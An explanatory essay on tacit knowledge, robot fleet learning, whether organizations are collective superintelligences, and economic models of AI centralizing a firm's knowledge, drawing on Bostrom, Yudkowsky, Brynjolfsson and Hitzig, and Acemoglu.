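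Ai and colleagues gave this program pictures of what the cameras should see a moment later, because words alone were not enough to train it. An instruction to open the fridge doesn't specify how to grip the handle, and they say the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to put into language. Polanyi thought a teacher's instructions always leave a gap for the pupil to fill, and here pictures and recorded movements fill part of it. A person can still help with words, as when somebody talked a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company could then train the program to generate similar instructions for itself.

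### What a new robot or site still has to learn

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses "embodiment gap" to mean the problems that still need work on a particular robot after engineers give it a model or data from other robots. A plan such as "open the drawer, then take out the spoon" may suit almost any robot, but a robot with five fingers needs different movements to carry it out than one with a two-fingered gripper.

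Google DeepMind trained the program in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) to control one kind of two-armed robot, then adapted it to another with a small amount of new data. The adapted program succeeded on 63% of attempts on average, performing about as well as, or slightly better than, a program trained for a single task. It performed much better than the single-task program when the scene or the shape of the objects changed. This suggests that some general ability transferred to the second robot, although the program still needed training data from that robot.

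Touch is harder to pool because many robots don't record it. The phone-packing program used only cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. A person pushing in a plug can feel that it has caught on the edge of the socket, but this program had to infer it from camera images or from a joint that had stopped moving. Video from cameras worn by welders would also miss most of a skilled welder's feel for the torch, no matter how many welders wore them.

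Fleets have an advantage with rare events, but only if they are large or work for a long time. Suppose a certain kind of jam happens once in every 1,000 hours of work. The chance of recording at least one in 60 hours, the amount of practice in Wang and colleagues' study, is

1 − e^(−60/1000) ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. A fleet of 1,000 robots would meet one every hour on average, and each robot could then benefit from an event that most of them had never encountered. Even so, somebody would have to notice the jam and mark it correctly.

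Some knowledge is also specific to a site or customer. Physical Intelligence says that adding recordings from Weave, another partner, to its training data reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. In October 2026, the company began letting other companies upload their own data and adapt its latest models to their robots. Customers would have less reason to do this if the general models already worked everywhere.

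Driverless taxis have the same problem when they move to a new city. Waymo uses the same basic driving software in several American cities, so a car in a new city can already recognize a cyclist and stop at a red light. But the company still maps a new area's lanes, kerbs and signs in detail before it carries passengers there. Driving habits also differ between cities. In Pittsburgh, a driver waiting to turn left often goes first when the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let this happen. A car from elsewhere would need to expect this even if it never made such a turn itself. This is close to what Collins meant by collective tacit knowledge when he wrote about cyclists in traffic. A car can't bring that knowledge from a city where people drive differently.

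### Copying a skill that nobody can state

Engineers can copy a robot's skill exactly by copying its weights, but they can't say which weights make it hold a charger at the right angle. The weights count as explicit knowledge under the usual definition because they are numbers in a file.

Calling the robots' weights explicit knowledge is still misleading, because people can learn little from reading them. Someone who reads a good manual can understand the method, check it and change one step. If a company redesigns its phone box, it can edit a line in the packers' manual, but it would probably have to give the robots more practice. Even an expert system could display the rule behind a piece of bad advice. With written instructions, knowledge that could be copied could almost always be stated too. Trained programs can be copied just as easily, even though the knowledge in their weights is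 hard to state.

People can sometimes state part of what a program has learned by watching it. Levine and colleagues briefly described how the arms picked up sponges, but their description leaves out how hard to push and what to do if the sponge slips, which the network handles. Training also copied some of the ability of the people who steered the phone-packing robots without requiring them to put it into words, and they are probably no better at explaining their movements than before.

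Intel's Copy Exactly! method had already shown that a company can copy something its engineers don't fully understand, such as the effect of a hose's length. Intel had to build another factory and match its equipment, whereas copying a file takes almost no effort. But the file is useful only with a suitable robot body. The phone-packing program worked on two new robots of the same model as the ones that had practised, so the researchers had in effect matched the equipment too.

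Fleet learning also changes who holds the knowledge. While the robots practise, their experience is dispersed, because each meets different situations. Once they all have the new program, every robot has the same skill, and losing one robot loses only the recordings it had not yet sent. A bad update would spread as easily as a good one. The skill still belongs to each robot rather than to the group, since each phone-packing robot worked at its own table and could do the whole job alone.

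The people around the robots still hold some of the necessary knowledge. To train π0.7, people scored attempts from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes. A T-shirt's owner decides how neatly it has to be folded, much as Collins thought the people who eat a loaf decide how much it can vary. The program can learn to match people's scores, but if their standards change, somebody has to score more T-shirts.

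## Whether an organization's knowledge makes it a collective superintelligence

Although any one of the phone-packing robots can do the whole job alone, no employee of ASML could build one of its machines alone. Some people conclude from facts like this that large organizations are already superintelligent. Whether they are right depends partly on what "superintelligent" means and partly on how much can be inferred about a group's intelligence from its knowledge.

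The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general fields, which excludes narrow tools such as calculators. He distinguishes three kinds. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general fields "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in wording that the EA Forum wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book.

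*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It adds that collective superintelligence differs a little from the other two, because combining many minds is a way of becoming faster or better rather than a separate improvement. Bostrom thought a collective could become a quality superintelligence if its members were integrated closely enough to act as a single mind.

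Nick Bostrom did not think any present organization was a collective superintelligence. He gave firms, countries and academic fields as examples of collective intelligence, and thought they would have to improve enormously to qualify. Adding 50% more people would not be enough. To show the scale he had in mind, he imagined a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton, that planet would have 700,000 such geniuses alive at once.

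Bostrom's definition excludes every existing company, because a collective superintelligence would have to outperform current systems, including companies. The standard also changes over time, and Bostrom accepted that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. People who call companies superintelligent must therefore be comparing them with something else, usually one person.

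### The case that organizations already qualify

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, argued in a talk at Harvard in November 2025 that "superintelligence is already all around us", according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. His examples were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that people cannot do on their own. The talk's abstract, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), also lists markets. Weyl gave the talk again at Columbia University in December and told the audience that "we are the superintelligence", according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It’s Social*.

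One of his examples is kaizen, the Japanese practice of continual small improvements. After the Second World War, factories gave workers selected information about the rest of the production process, which helped them improve their own step. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about a car, so they had to guess which facts mattered most.

Weyl also argues that groups depend on common knowledge, the highest level in Halpern and Moses's hierarchy. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can be sure that the others see it until a child says so. If he is right, a group can lose an ability because its members no longer know what the others know, even if none of them has forgotten anything.

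Weyl's examples are good evidence that groups have abilities that individuals lack, but weaker evidence of superintelligence. Kaizen shows that better-informed workers can improve a factory, but not that the factory is more intelligent than its best engineer. In the discussion after the Harvard talk, Weyl said that an intelligent system should monitor its own functioning and respond to new information by some internal logic, and that this matters more than completing a task as a human would. A company with monthly accounts meets this standard, but a thermostat arguably does too. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, makes the more modest claim that corporations are intelligent agents that share the planet with individual humans, which does not imply that corporations are more intelligent than those humans.

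Some experiments suggest that groups think better than individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys several studies, most of them old. In 1932, Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. When groups rejected a suggestion, it was usually wrong, and usually someone other than its proposer had spotted the mistake. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. When Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions in 1952, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

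Most of these results compare a group with an average person, which is an easier test than comparing it with its own best member. Suppose one person in four can solve a certain puzzle. The chance that a random group of four includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

so the group could succeed almost three times as often as an individual, even if the other members did nothing except recognize the right answer.

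A 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, also in AI Impacts' survey, is harder to explain this way. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, which suggests that groups have something like a general ability of their own. Their performance had more to do with how well members coordinated than with the members' average or highest intelligence. But the study compared groups with each other, so even the top group could have done worse than its smartest member working alone.

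### Work that divides and work that doesn't

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, accepts that companies resemble a collective superintelligence in that they far exceed any individual at work that divides into many "human-sized pieces", such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. The site also argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

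Games provide some evidence on whether an organization's knowledge makes it a collective superintelligence. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, objects to the idea by contrasting airliner design with Go. Boeing can design a much better aircraft than any single Boeing engineer can. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a large number of people who chose their moves together over the internet.

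Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked how much a group gains when everybody suggests an idea and the group keeps the best one. In his model, the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. For two people, the average quality of the better idea is

100 + 20/√π ≈ 111

The best idea averages about 131 with 10 people, about 150 with 100 people and about 165 with 1,000. (Miles quoted lower figures, which would fit a narrower spread.) Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. With the whole population of the Earth, the best idea would average only about 230.

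Miles considered this too generous to companies. The model assumes that people's ideas are independent, although colleagues who trained together will often think of the same thing. It also assumes that the group can recognize the best idea. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. A committee of strong players would probably have rejected that move if an employee had proposed it.

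Companies are also limited in speed. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, and 20 of those days are for steps that have to follow one another. If n people share the rest perfectly, the project takes

20 + 80/n days

Ten people would need 28 days, and a thousand would still need slightly more than 20. So a company can do a vast amount of work in a year and still take weeks to answer a letter.

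Yudkowsky also proposes a test of instrumental efficiency, which an agent passes if people can't find a better way for it to reach its goals than the one it has chosen. Companies fail this test, because their share prices often jump when they dismiss a chief executive or drop a policy, which suggests that outsiders had already seen the mistake. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* therefore concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. But the test is stricter than Bostrom's definition, since a mind could greatly outperform every human in almost every field and still make an occasional error that a human would notice. Yudkowsky's observation that companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee is a stronger objection, because it suggests that they can waste the intelligence they have.

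One reader argued in reply to AISafety.info that people could in principle organize themselves so cleverly that their interactions would reproduce the workings of a greater mind. This seems possible, since no single brain cell understands anything. But brain cells exchange signals many times a second, while employees in every existing company have to put their thoughts into words, which is hard to do with tacit knowledge.

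### From knowing more to being smarter

ASML and TSMC can do things that none of their members can do, and the same is probably true of pencil companies. It doesn't follow that such an organization is more intelligent than each of its members.

Some of what organizations achieve, even in mental work, comes from having more people rather than greater intelligence, just as a removal firm can carry a piano that none of its employees could lift alone. The Palau's navigators needed a team in harbour partly because one person couldn't stand on both sides of the ship. A fairer comparison would give one member the same tools and total working time as the organization. If a thousand engineers take three years to design a chip, they do 3,000 years of work, or more than 60 careers' worth. An engineer who could live that long and forget nothing might be able to design the chip herself. If so, the company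 produces much more than she does in the same time, but it may not be more intelligent.

An organization may also have an ability because of something somebody worked out long ago. *Superintelligence 5* imagines a thief stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company's intelligence contributes, if at all, through procedures and incentives that managers may have spent months or years designing. A library is an extreme case, because it holds more knowledge than any of its readers but can't think about a question that none of its books answers.

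A group can have knowledge that nobody ever worked out. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of people who prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by following steps handed down over generations. They don't know what some of the steps are for. The method works as long as nothing changes, but if they lose one of the materials, they will struggle to choose a substitute.

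According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, experiments show that people can improve a technique in this way without accurately understanding why it works, so long as they copy the successful versions. Suppose a factory tries 500 small changes over the years. One in ten raises output by 2%, and the managers keep only those. Output will then be

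1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7

times what it was, even if nobody can explain any of the 50 improvements. The factory can do something that no one there could have designed, but this doesn't mean it can design anything else.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of one of the best-known of these experiments. Ninety people, in chains of five, tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Each person had five tries, then gave the next person two of their arrangements, the times and a short written theory. By the fourth person, the wheels always came close to the highest speed physically possible.

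They could hardly have managed this in 20 tries by choosing arrangements at random, but they might have done it by keeping whatever worked and altering it slightly. The team that first ran the experiment concluded that people can improve a technology without understanding it. A second team thought that individual reasoning played an important part. Högberg and colleagues argue that the experiment can't show which team is right, because it measures what people do, not how they think. Similarly, a company's excellent chip could come from deep understanding, from years of keeping what worked, or from both.

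### Should it matter where the ability came from?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. By this definition, two chip makers with the same yield could differ greatly in intelligence if, with the same resources, one took two years to reach it and the other took six.

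Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developer. This distinction is useful for thinking about companies because head office in effect develops their procedures. A new employee at Target may never have met a thief before, but the people who wrote her instructions anticipated thieves. To find out how well the company thinks, one would have to see how it handles something that neither she nor they expected.

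Others find his definition attractive but disagree on how much it covers. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) welcomes it for moving attention from results to the process of learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it.

A defender of organizations could reply that we should judge intelligence by performance, wherever the ability came from. We don't usually think less of a physician because she learned about bacteria from a textbook. The human brain is itself a product of evolution, a very long process of trial and error. Bostrom's definition mentions only performance. If a company reliably makes things that the cleverest person alive could not make, it may seem arbitrary to discount this because some of its methods are old or poorly understood.

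This reply seems right about where abilities come from, but it doesn't show that the library is superintelligent. Anyone who judges by performance still has to choose the tasks, and a fair selection would include unfamiliar ones. A physician who has learned from textbooks can think about a patient whose symptoms fit none of them. Companies have an advantage over libraries because they employ people who can think about new problems. But their performance on those problems depends on how well the people combine their thinking, which stored knowledge doesn't guarantee.

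### A chip maker as a test case

Chip makers are a good test because they seem to have as strong a claim to collective superintelligence as any company. It helps to ask how broad a chip maker's ability is, how it handles a new problem, and whether it exceeds its best member in judgement or only in output.

TSMC's ability is narrow by Bostrom's standard. It vastly outperforms any individual at making chips, but Miles notes that a calculator also outperforms everybody at arithmetic. TSMC also handles hiring, legal work and construction, and may do more of each than one person could, but it has shown no sign of superhuman skill in them. Its American factories ran into ordinary trouble with costs and permits. Its employees can presumably also cook, sing and play chess, but working for the same company doesn't make them better at any of these.

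Chip makers handle new problems better than the comparison with a library suggests. TSMC's move to 2-nanometre chips must have taken more than repeating old routines. But much of a chip factory's ability is stored, and Intel's Copy Exactly! method transferred it between factories without requiring anyone to understand all of it. Before Intel had that method, one transferred process took about a year to match the original factory's yields. That may be impressive, since an individual couldn't have solved the problem at all, but it is a long time for a superintelligence to spend on a problem in its own speciality.

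Judgement is the hardest of the three to assess. Suppose three engineers vote on whether a proposed change is safe. If each is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

or about 90% of the time, which is better than any of them. But if one engineer is right 95% of the time and the others 70%, the majority will be right only about 89% of the time. The company would do better to let the best engineer decide, provided it knew who that was.

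When Intel considered a furnace-loading change, reviewers raised different worries, and the resulting experiments probably led to a sounder decision than one engineer would have reached alone. Craig Barrett, however, imposed the Copy Exactly! method on his senior executives without a real vote. If the method was as good as Intel says, the company's judgement in that case was Barrett's alone, and a vote might have made it worse.

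A chip maker could test this with fairly little effort. Before each proposed process change, it could ask its senior engineers to write down separately what they expect to happen, then compare their predictions and the review board's decision with the result. After a few hundred changes, it would know whether the board was regularly right when the best engineer was wrong.

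## Whether one AI system could hold an organization's knowledge

When economists first argued about centralizing knowledge, they were discussing whole countries. In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist government could not plan an economy efficiently. Without private owners to trade them, factories and machines would have no real prices, so planners couldn't tell which uses were worth their cost. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. In his 1945 essay, which was mainly a reply to them, Hayek argued that no board would ever have the necessary data. In the 1960s, Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second, but it would still need the data that Hayek said no board would have.

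AI might also supply the data, at least within a company. The pump firm could train one system on everything its mechanics have recorded. Even if that system held all they know about jammed pumps, somebody would still have to act on that knowledge, learn about next year's pumps and explain to a safety inspector why a repair was sound. A system could do one of these tasks well and the others badly.

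### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by making local knowledge transferable and by letting headquarters process more of it. Their model centers on who owns the business's assets, and one of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers.

Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns her own. Nobody can foresee everything, so no contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. She decides that herself, and the parties bargain over the earnings afterwards. If the bargaining fails, a manager who owns her café can carry on without the chain, but a manager whose café belongs to headquarters can't. The owner therefore gets a larger share of the earnings from what she has learned, which gives her more reason to learn it.

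But headquarters can coordinate the cafés it owns. Suppose a little extra effort by a manager would earn £100 if she worked with headquarters and they had only her café, £20 if she worked alone, and £150 if headquarters controlled both cafés. The model uses two ratios:

- α, the share she can achieve alone, is 20/100 = 0.2.
- λ, the gain from coordination, is 150/100 = 1.5.

To divide the earnings, the model imagines the three parties joining the business in every possible order, and pays each of them the average of what they add. There are six orders. In three of them, the manager arrives before headquarters, so she adds only what she could earn alone. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the remaining two she arrives last, when all the assets are already available whoever owns them. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

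λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which means λ > 1 + 3α

With an α of 0.2, λ has to be above 1.6, so the £150 in the example is not quite enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out that headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership can therefore be better even when λ is lower.

This assumes that headquarters can own what the manager knows. If it can't, the model leads to Hayek's answer, and the managers should own the cafés. Headquarters can't use an oven without someone who knows what to bake, so owning the oven takes away the manager's fallback without strengthening headquarters' incentives. AI changes this result only if it can turn the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can have without her.

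The model assumes that one AI system can hold an organization's knowledge, so evidence for this has to come from elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to scanned archives, to systems trained on experts' transcripts or on data from fleets of vehicles, and to patterns that no person could list, such as those that programs use to predict protein shapes. The customer-support study and the copied robot skills are also good evidence that some individual know-how can be transferred, but neither shows that a system can absorb what people can do only as a group.

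### When headquarters can't keep up

Headquarters may have all the information and still be unable to deal with it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their businesses at a time. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the condition requires λ to be above about 6.2 if headquarters can process two of the cafés, about 2.5 if it can process five, and about 1.24 if it can process all ten. The first threshold is so high because headquarters gets the benefit of coordination at only two cafés, while all ten managers have lost their fallback. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

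Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare headquarters owning everything with headquarters owning nothing, but a real chain could own the two cafés it can manage and leave the rest to franchisees. Their slides for a September 2025 workshop describe something closer to this, with more knowledge moving to the centre as headquarters' capacity grows. They also assume that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same factor whether it links two cafés or ten. They don't estimate λ or α for any real company, so the thresholds indicate which way AI would push a company but not how far.

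### Walmart and the evidence so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields's baking software and Walmart as evidence that decisions are already moving to the centre. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through what was then the largest private satellite network in the United States. Headquarters could see sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system generated orders for each store and shared live data with suppliers. Managers in Bentonville, rather than in the stores, decided what each store would stock and how much.

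Hayek's shopkeeper might have known about surplus stock, or about one customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, when a distant executive did not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that software analysing Walmart's checkout data can give the executive the advantage instead. That seems right for facts a till can record, and it answers Hayek's complaint that statistics arrive late and leave out the details. But a till doesn't record what customers looked for and couldn't find. Walmart also did most of this decades before language models, with people at headquarters making the decisions, so the example is better evidence about moving explicit facts quickly than about capturing tacit knowledge.

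Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures for whole industries. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Companies that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger. But a company can take over a market and still let its local managers make decisions, and cheap imports or mergers could explain some of the growth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue, and they suggest testing whether companies that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers.

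In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, which failed to make a profit after some choices that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call "comically bad". The model is now well out of date, so its failure is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

Several limits could keep one AI system from holding all of an organization's knowledge and making all its decisions. People may remain better at reading faces and at handling rare cases with little data. A rover on Mars has to act for itself because radio signals take minutes to arrive. Even a company run entirely by AI systems would meet situations that nobody had planned for, so some of those systems might need the authority to decide on the spot. The law may also require a human decision, or people may want one, as when a judge passes sentence.

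Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. In their slides, they accept that some knowledge can't be codified but reply that this objection "fights the premise of the workshop", which was about AI that can do all human cognitive work. That is a fair reply at such a workshop, but it means they describe what would follow if AI could take over local knowledge, without showing that it can.

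### Knowledge can move outwards too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move decisions away from headquarters. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is held at headquarters, in skills such as marketing and managing suppliers, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI makes those skills transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan her stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He expects powerful AI to spread quickly, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

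Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conceded that headquarters' knowledge could move outwards, but they think central control will still be better where decisions depend heavily on each other. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects billion-dollar companies run by one person, and the two sides interpret this prediction differently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count it as centralization, presumably because one person would make decisions that used to involve thousands of people. Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralization, because individuals could compete with large corporations.

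The answer probably depends on which knowledge is scarce. A general model that anyone can rent should help an independent restaurant about as much as it helps a chain, but a model trained on the private records of a thousand restaurants will help only whoever controls those records. Goldfarb's evidence is mostly about general models, whereas Walmart's advantage came from private data.

A central system can also hold knowledge without making the decisions. In the customer-support study, one AI model held many of the best agents' methods, but each agent still decided what to send. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not treat this arrangement as a separate case, because their model is about who owns the assets.

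### One system or several?

If a company holds its knowledge in AI systems, a single system may learn less well than several. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a group of people who each start with a noisy estimate of some fact. Each person keeps revising their estimate by averaging the estimates of people they listen to with an AI's answer, and the AI learns from everyone's current estimates.

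Imagine that eight people on a factory's day shift think a new adhesive takes 10 minutes to set, and two on the night shift think it takes 20. If all ten estimates are equally reliable, the best combined estimate is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 minutes

But if the day shift writes nine-tenths of the reports the AI learns from, the AI will answer 11. People then move towards 11, and the AI learns its own answer back from their next reports.

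The researchers found that if the AI retrains too quickly, practically no way of weighting different people's views reliably improves learning compared with having no AI. To be reliable, the improvement has to hold across a range of possible networks, because whoever trains the AI won't know exactly who listens to whom. Separate systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, reliably improved learning. Replacing them with one general system made learning worse on at least one topic.

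This gives a company reason to be careful about training a system on its own answers, and perhaps to keep separate systems for separate specialities. But the result applies less directly to a factory than to public opinion, because nobody in the model gets new evidence after the start, while someone at the factory can get it by timing the adhesive.

### Knowledge that doesn't exist yet

Economists of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, also object to central planning on the grounds that much local knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. A café manager who wonders whether people would buy cardamom buns can't look up the answer, and her customers may not know it either. She finds out by baking some and seeing whether they sell. If most local knowledge arises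 like this, no system could collect it all beforehand, however well it read the records.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig largely leave this problem out. In their model, the manager already has her local knowledge at the start, and headquarters either can or can't take it over. She can keep learning about her neighbourhood, but the model doesn't cover whether headquarters could do that learning without her.

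The Austrian economists' objection is strong against a central system that only reads records, but much weaker against one that can run its own experiments. Google's robot arms learned to pick up a sponge by trial and error, without anyone telling them how. A café chain could sell cardamom buns in ten of its shops, compare the results with ten that don't sell them, and learn more than one manager could from her own shop.

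Variety is harder for a central system to replace. Suppose any new product has a 5% chance of success. If twenty independent managers each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If headquarters picks one product for all twenty cafés, the product has a 5% chance of succeeding. Headquarters could order twenty different trials instead, but it would have to accept about nineteen failures. A system trained on past sales might also keep proposing products like those that sold before, unless somebody designed it to explore.

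### Where the next experts come from

A company that moves its experts' knowledge into a central system may also stop producing experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which young workers accept low pay to do routine tasks for experienced workers because they learn by watching them. When machines can do the routine tasks cheaply enough, the experts hire fewer novices, and each novice learns from fewer experts. Production gets cheaper immediately, but the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been.

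Experts have too little reason to prevent automation from reducing what novices learn. Novices can't judge in advance whose knowledge is most worth having, so an especially good expert can't charge more to teach them. Novices also can't afford to pay for lessons, except by working for very low wages. With moderate automation, knowledge still grows, but more slowly. If automation leaves novices too few tasks, each generation knows less than the last and growth eventually stops.

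Ide estimates how much this could reduce annual growth in output per person, in percentage points:

loss = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate before automation, a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on knowledge, and θ reflects how widely experts differ in skill. People spend T years as novices and another T as experts. With g = 0.02, x = 0.65, θ = 0.5 and T = 20, automating 5% of the tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. In the second case, Ide adds a one-off productivity gain of 7%, taken from other economists' forecasts. Slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

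He presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. He leaves out any help AI gives to innovation, and he assumes that the automated tasks would have taught novices something and that companies create no new junior jobs to replace the old ones. The results are also sensitive to θ. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.28 reduces the larger loss from 0.35 points to about 0.1.

There is some evidence that AI and other automation are reducing opportunities to learn. Ide cites studies of surgery and investment banking in which senior staff used robots or software for work that juniors used to do, and the juniors got less practice. He also cites a finding that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13%, while older workers' employment held steady or rose. Employment figures don't measure learning, though, and a company with fewer juniors could train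 each of them better.

AI could replace some of the lost teaching. Ide also considers "co-pilots", AI systems that experienced workers consult. These would help people who learned too little when they were young, but would also give young people less reason to learn. The support agents kept working faster when their tool failed, which is limited evidence that people can learn from such a system as well as rely on it.

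### Could general knowledge collapse?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how accurate AI advice can reduce a profession's general knowledge, whether or not the profession relies on apprenticeships. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about each patient. In the model, her effort to understand her patients also adds a little to what the profession knows, but she isn't rewarded for that contribution. If an AI gives her accurate advice about each patient, she makes less effort, and the profession learns less while its general knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.

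The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's estimates are closer to the truth. If each generation's effort adds E, and changes in the world add an amount s of uncertainty, the next generation's precision X′ is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + s

Suppose X is 5 and s is 0.1. If each generation adds 5, X stays at 5. If AI cuts this contribution to 2.5, X falls to about 4.3 in the next generation and eventually settles at about 3.9, so general knowledge declines but doesn't collapse.

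A collapse requires people's effort to keep falling. As general knowledge gets worse, specific knowledge becomes less useful, because a detailed account of a patient's symptoms doesn't help a doctor who can't interpret them. People then make even less effort, and X falls again. If E dropped to zero, X would fall from 5 to 3.3, 2.5 and 2 over three generations, and would keep falling towards zero.

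How far knowledge declines depends on how strongly people respond to rewards. In the basic model, total collapse can be stable only if a 1% fall in the payoff from effort reduces effort by more than 4% when little knowledge is left, which is a very strong response. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that this sensitivity is crucial and has not been measured.

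The critique also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that some knowledge then survives even in the worst outcome. AI can still erode the rest unless the data it generates is a perfect substitute for human effort. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Ide's model includes them and still predicts a loss if enough entry-level work disappears.

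The most often cited evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Public knowledge sharing there fell by 25%, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the decline in activity to people asking AI instead. Some of the missing posts may have repeated old questions, in which case the public lost little, but answers to new questions may now stay in private chats.

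A company is in a better position than a profession to preserve collective knowledge, because it benefits from what its employees learn and can pay them to learn. MIT Stone Center's research summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) suggests that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode collective knowledge but not eliminate it. But a company has less reason to pay for training if its best people are likely to leave for a competitor.

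Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest limiting the accuracy of AI advice so that people keep making an effort, but their critics consider this politically infeasible. A company might get some of the same benefit without making its system less accurate. It could have engineers write down their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, or leave some routine work to juniors even when the system could do it more cheaply.

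### Explaining it to the people in charge

Managers, inspectors and customers may need reasons as well as results. Ide notes that people can apply what a language model has learned but can't readily interpret it. The system can produce a fluent explanation on request, but that explanation may not describe what led to the recommendation.

Suppose an AI system that runs several chip factories recommends a longer cooling hose. It has data from every site and may well be right. Under Intel's rules, an engineer proposing this change would have to write a white paper, and reviewers who knew the machines would look for anything the engineer had missed, as they did with the furnace racks. If the system writes the white paper, the reviewers still need enough experience to notice what it left out. They got that experience by running the machines, which the system now does.

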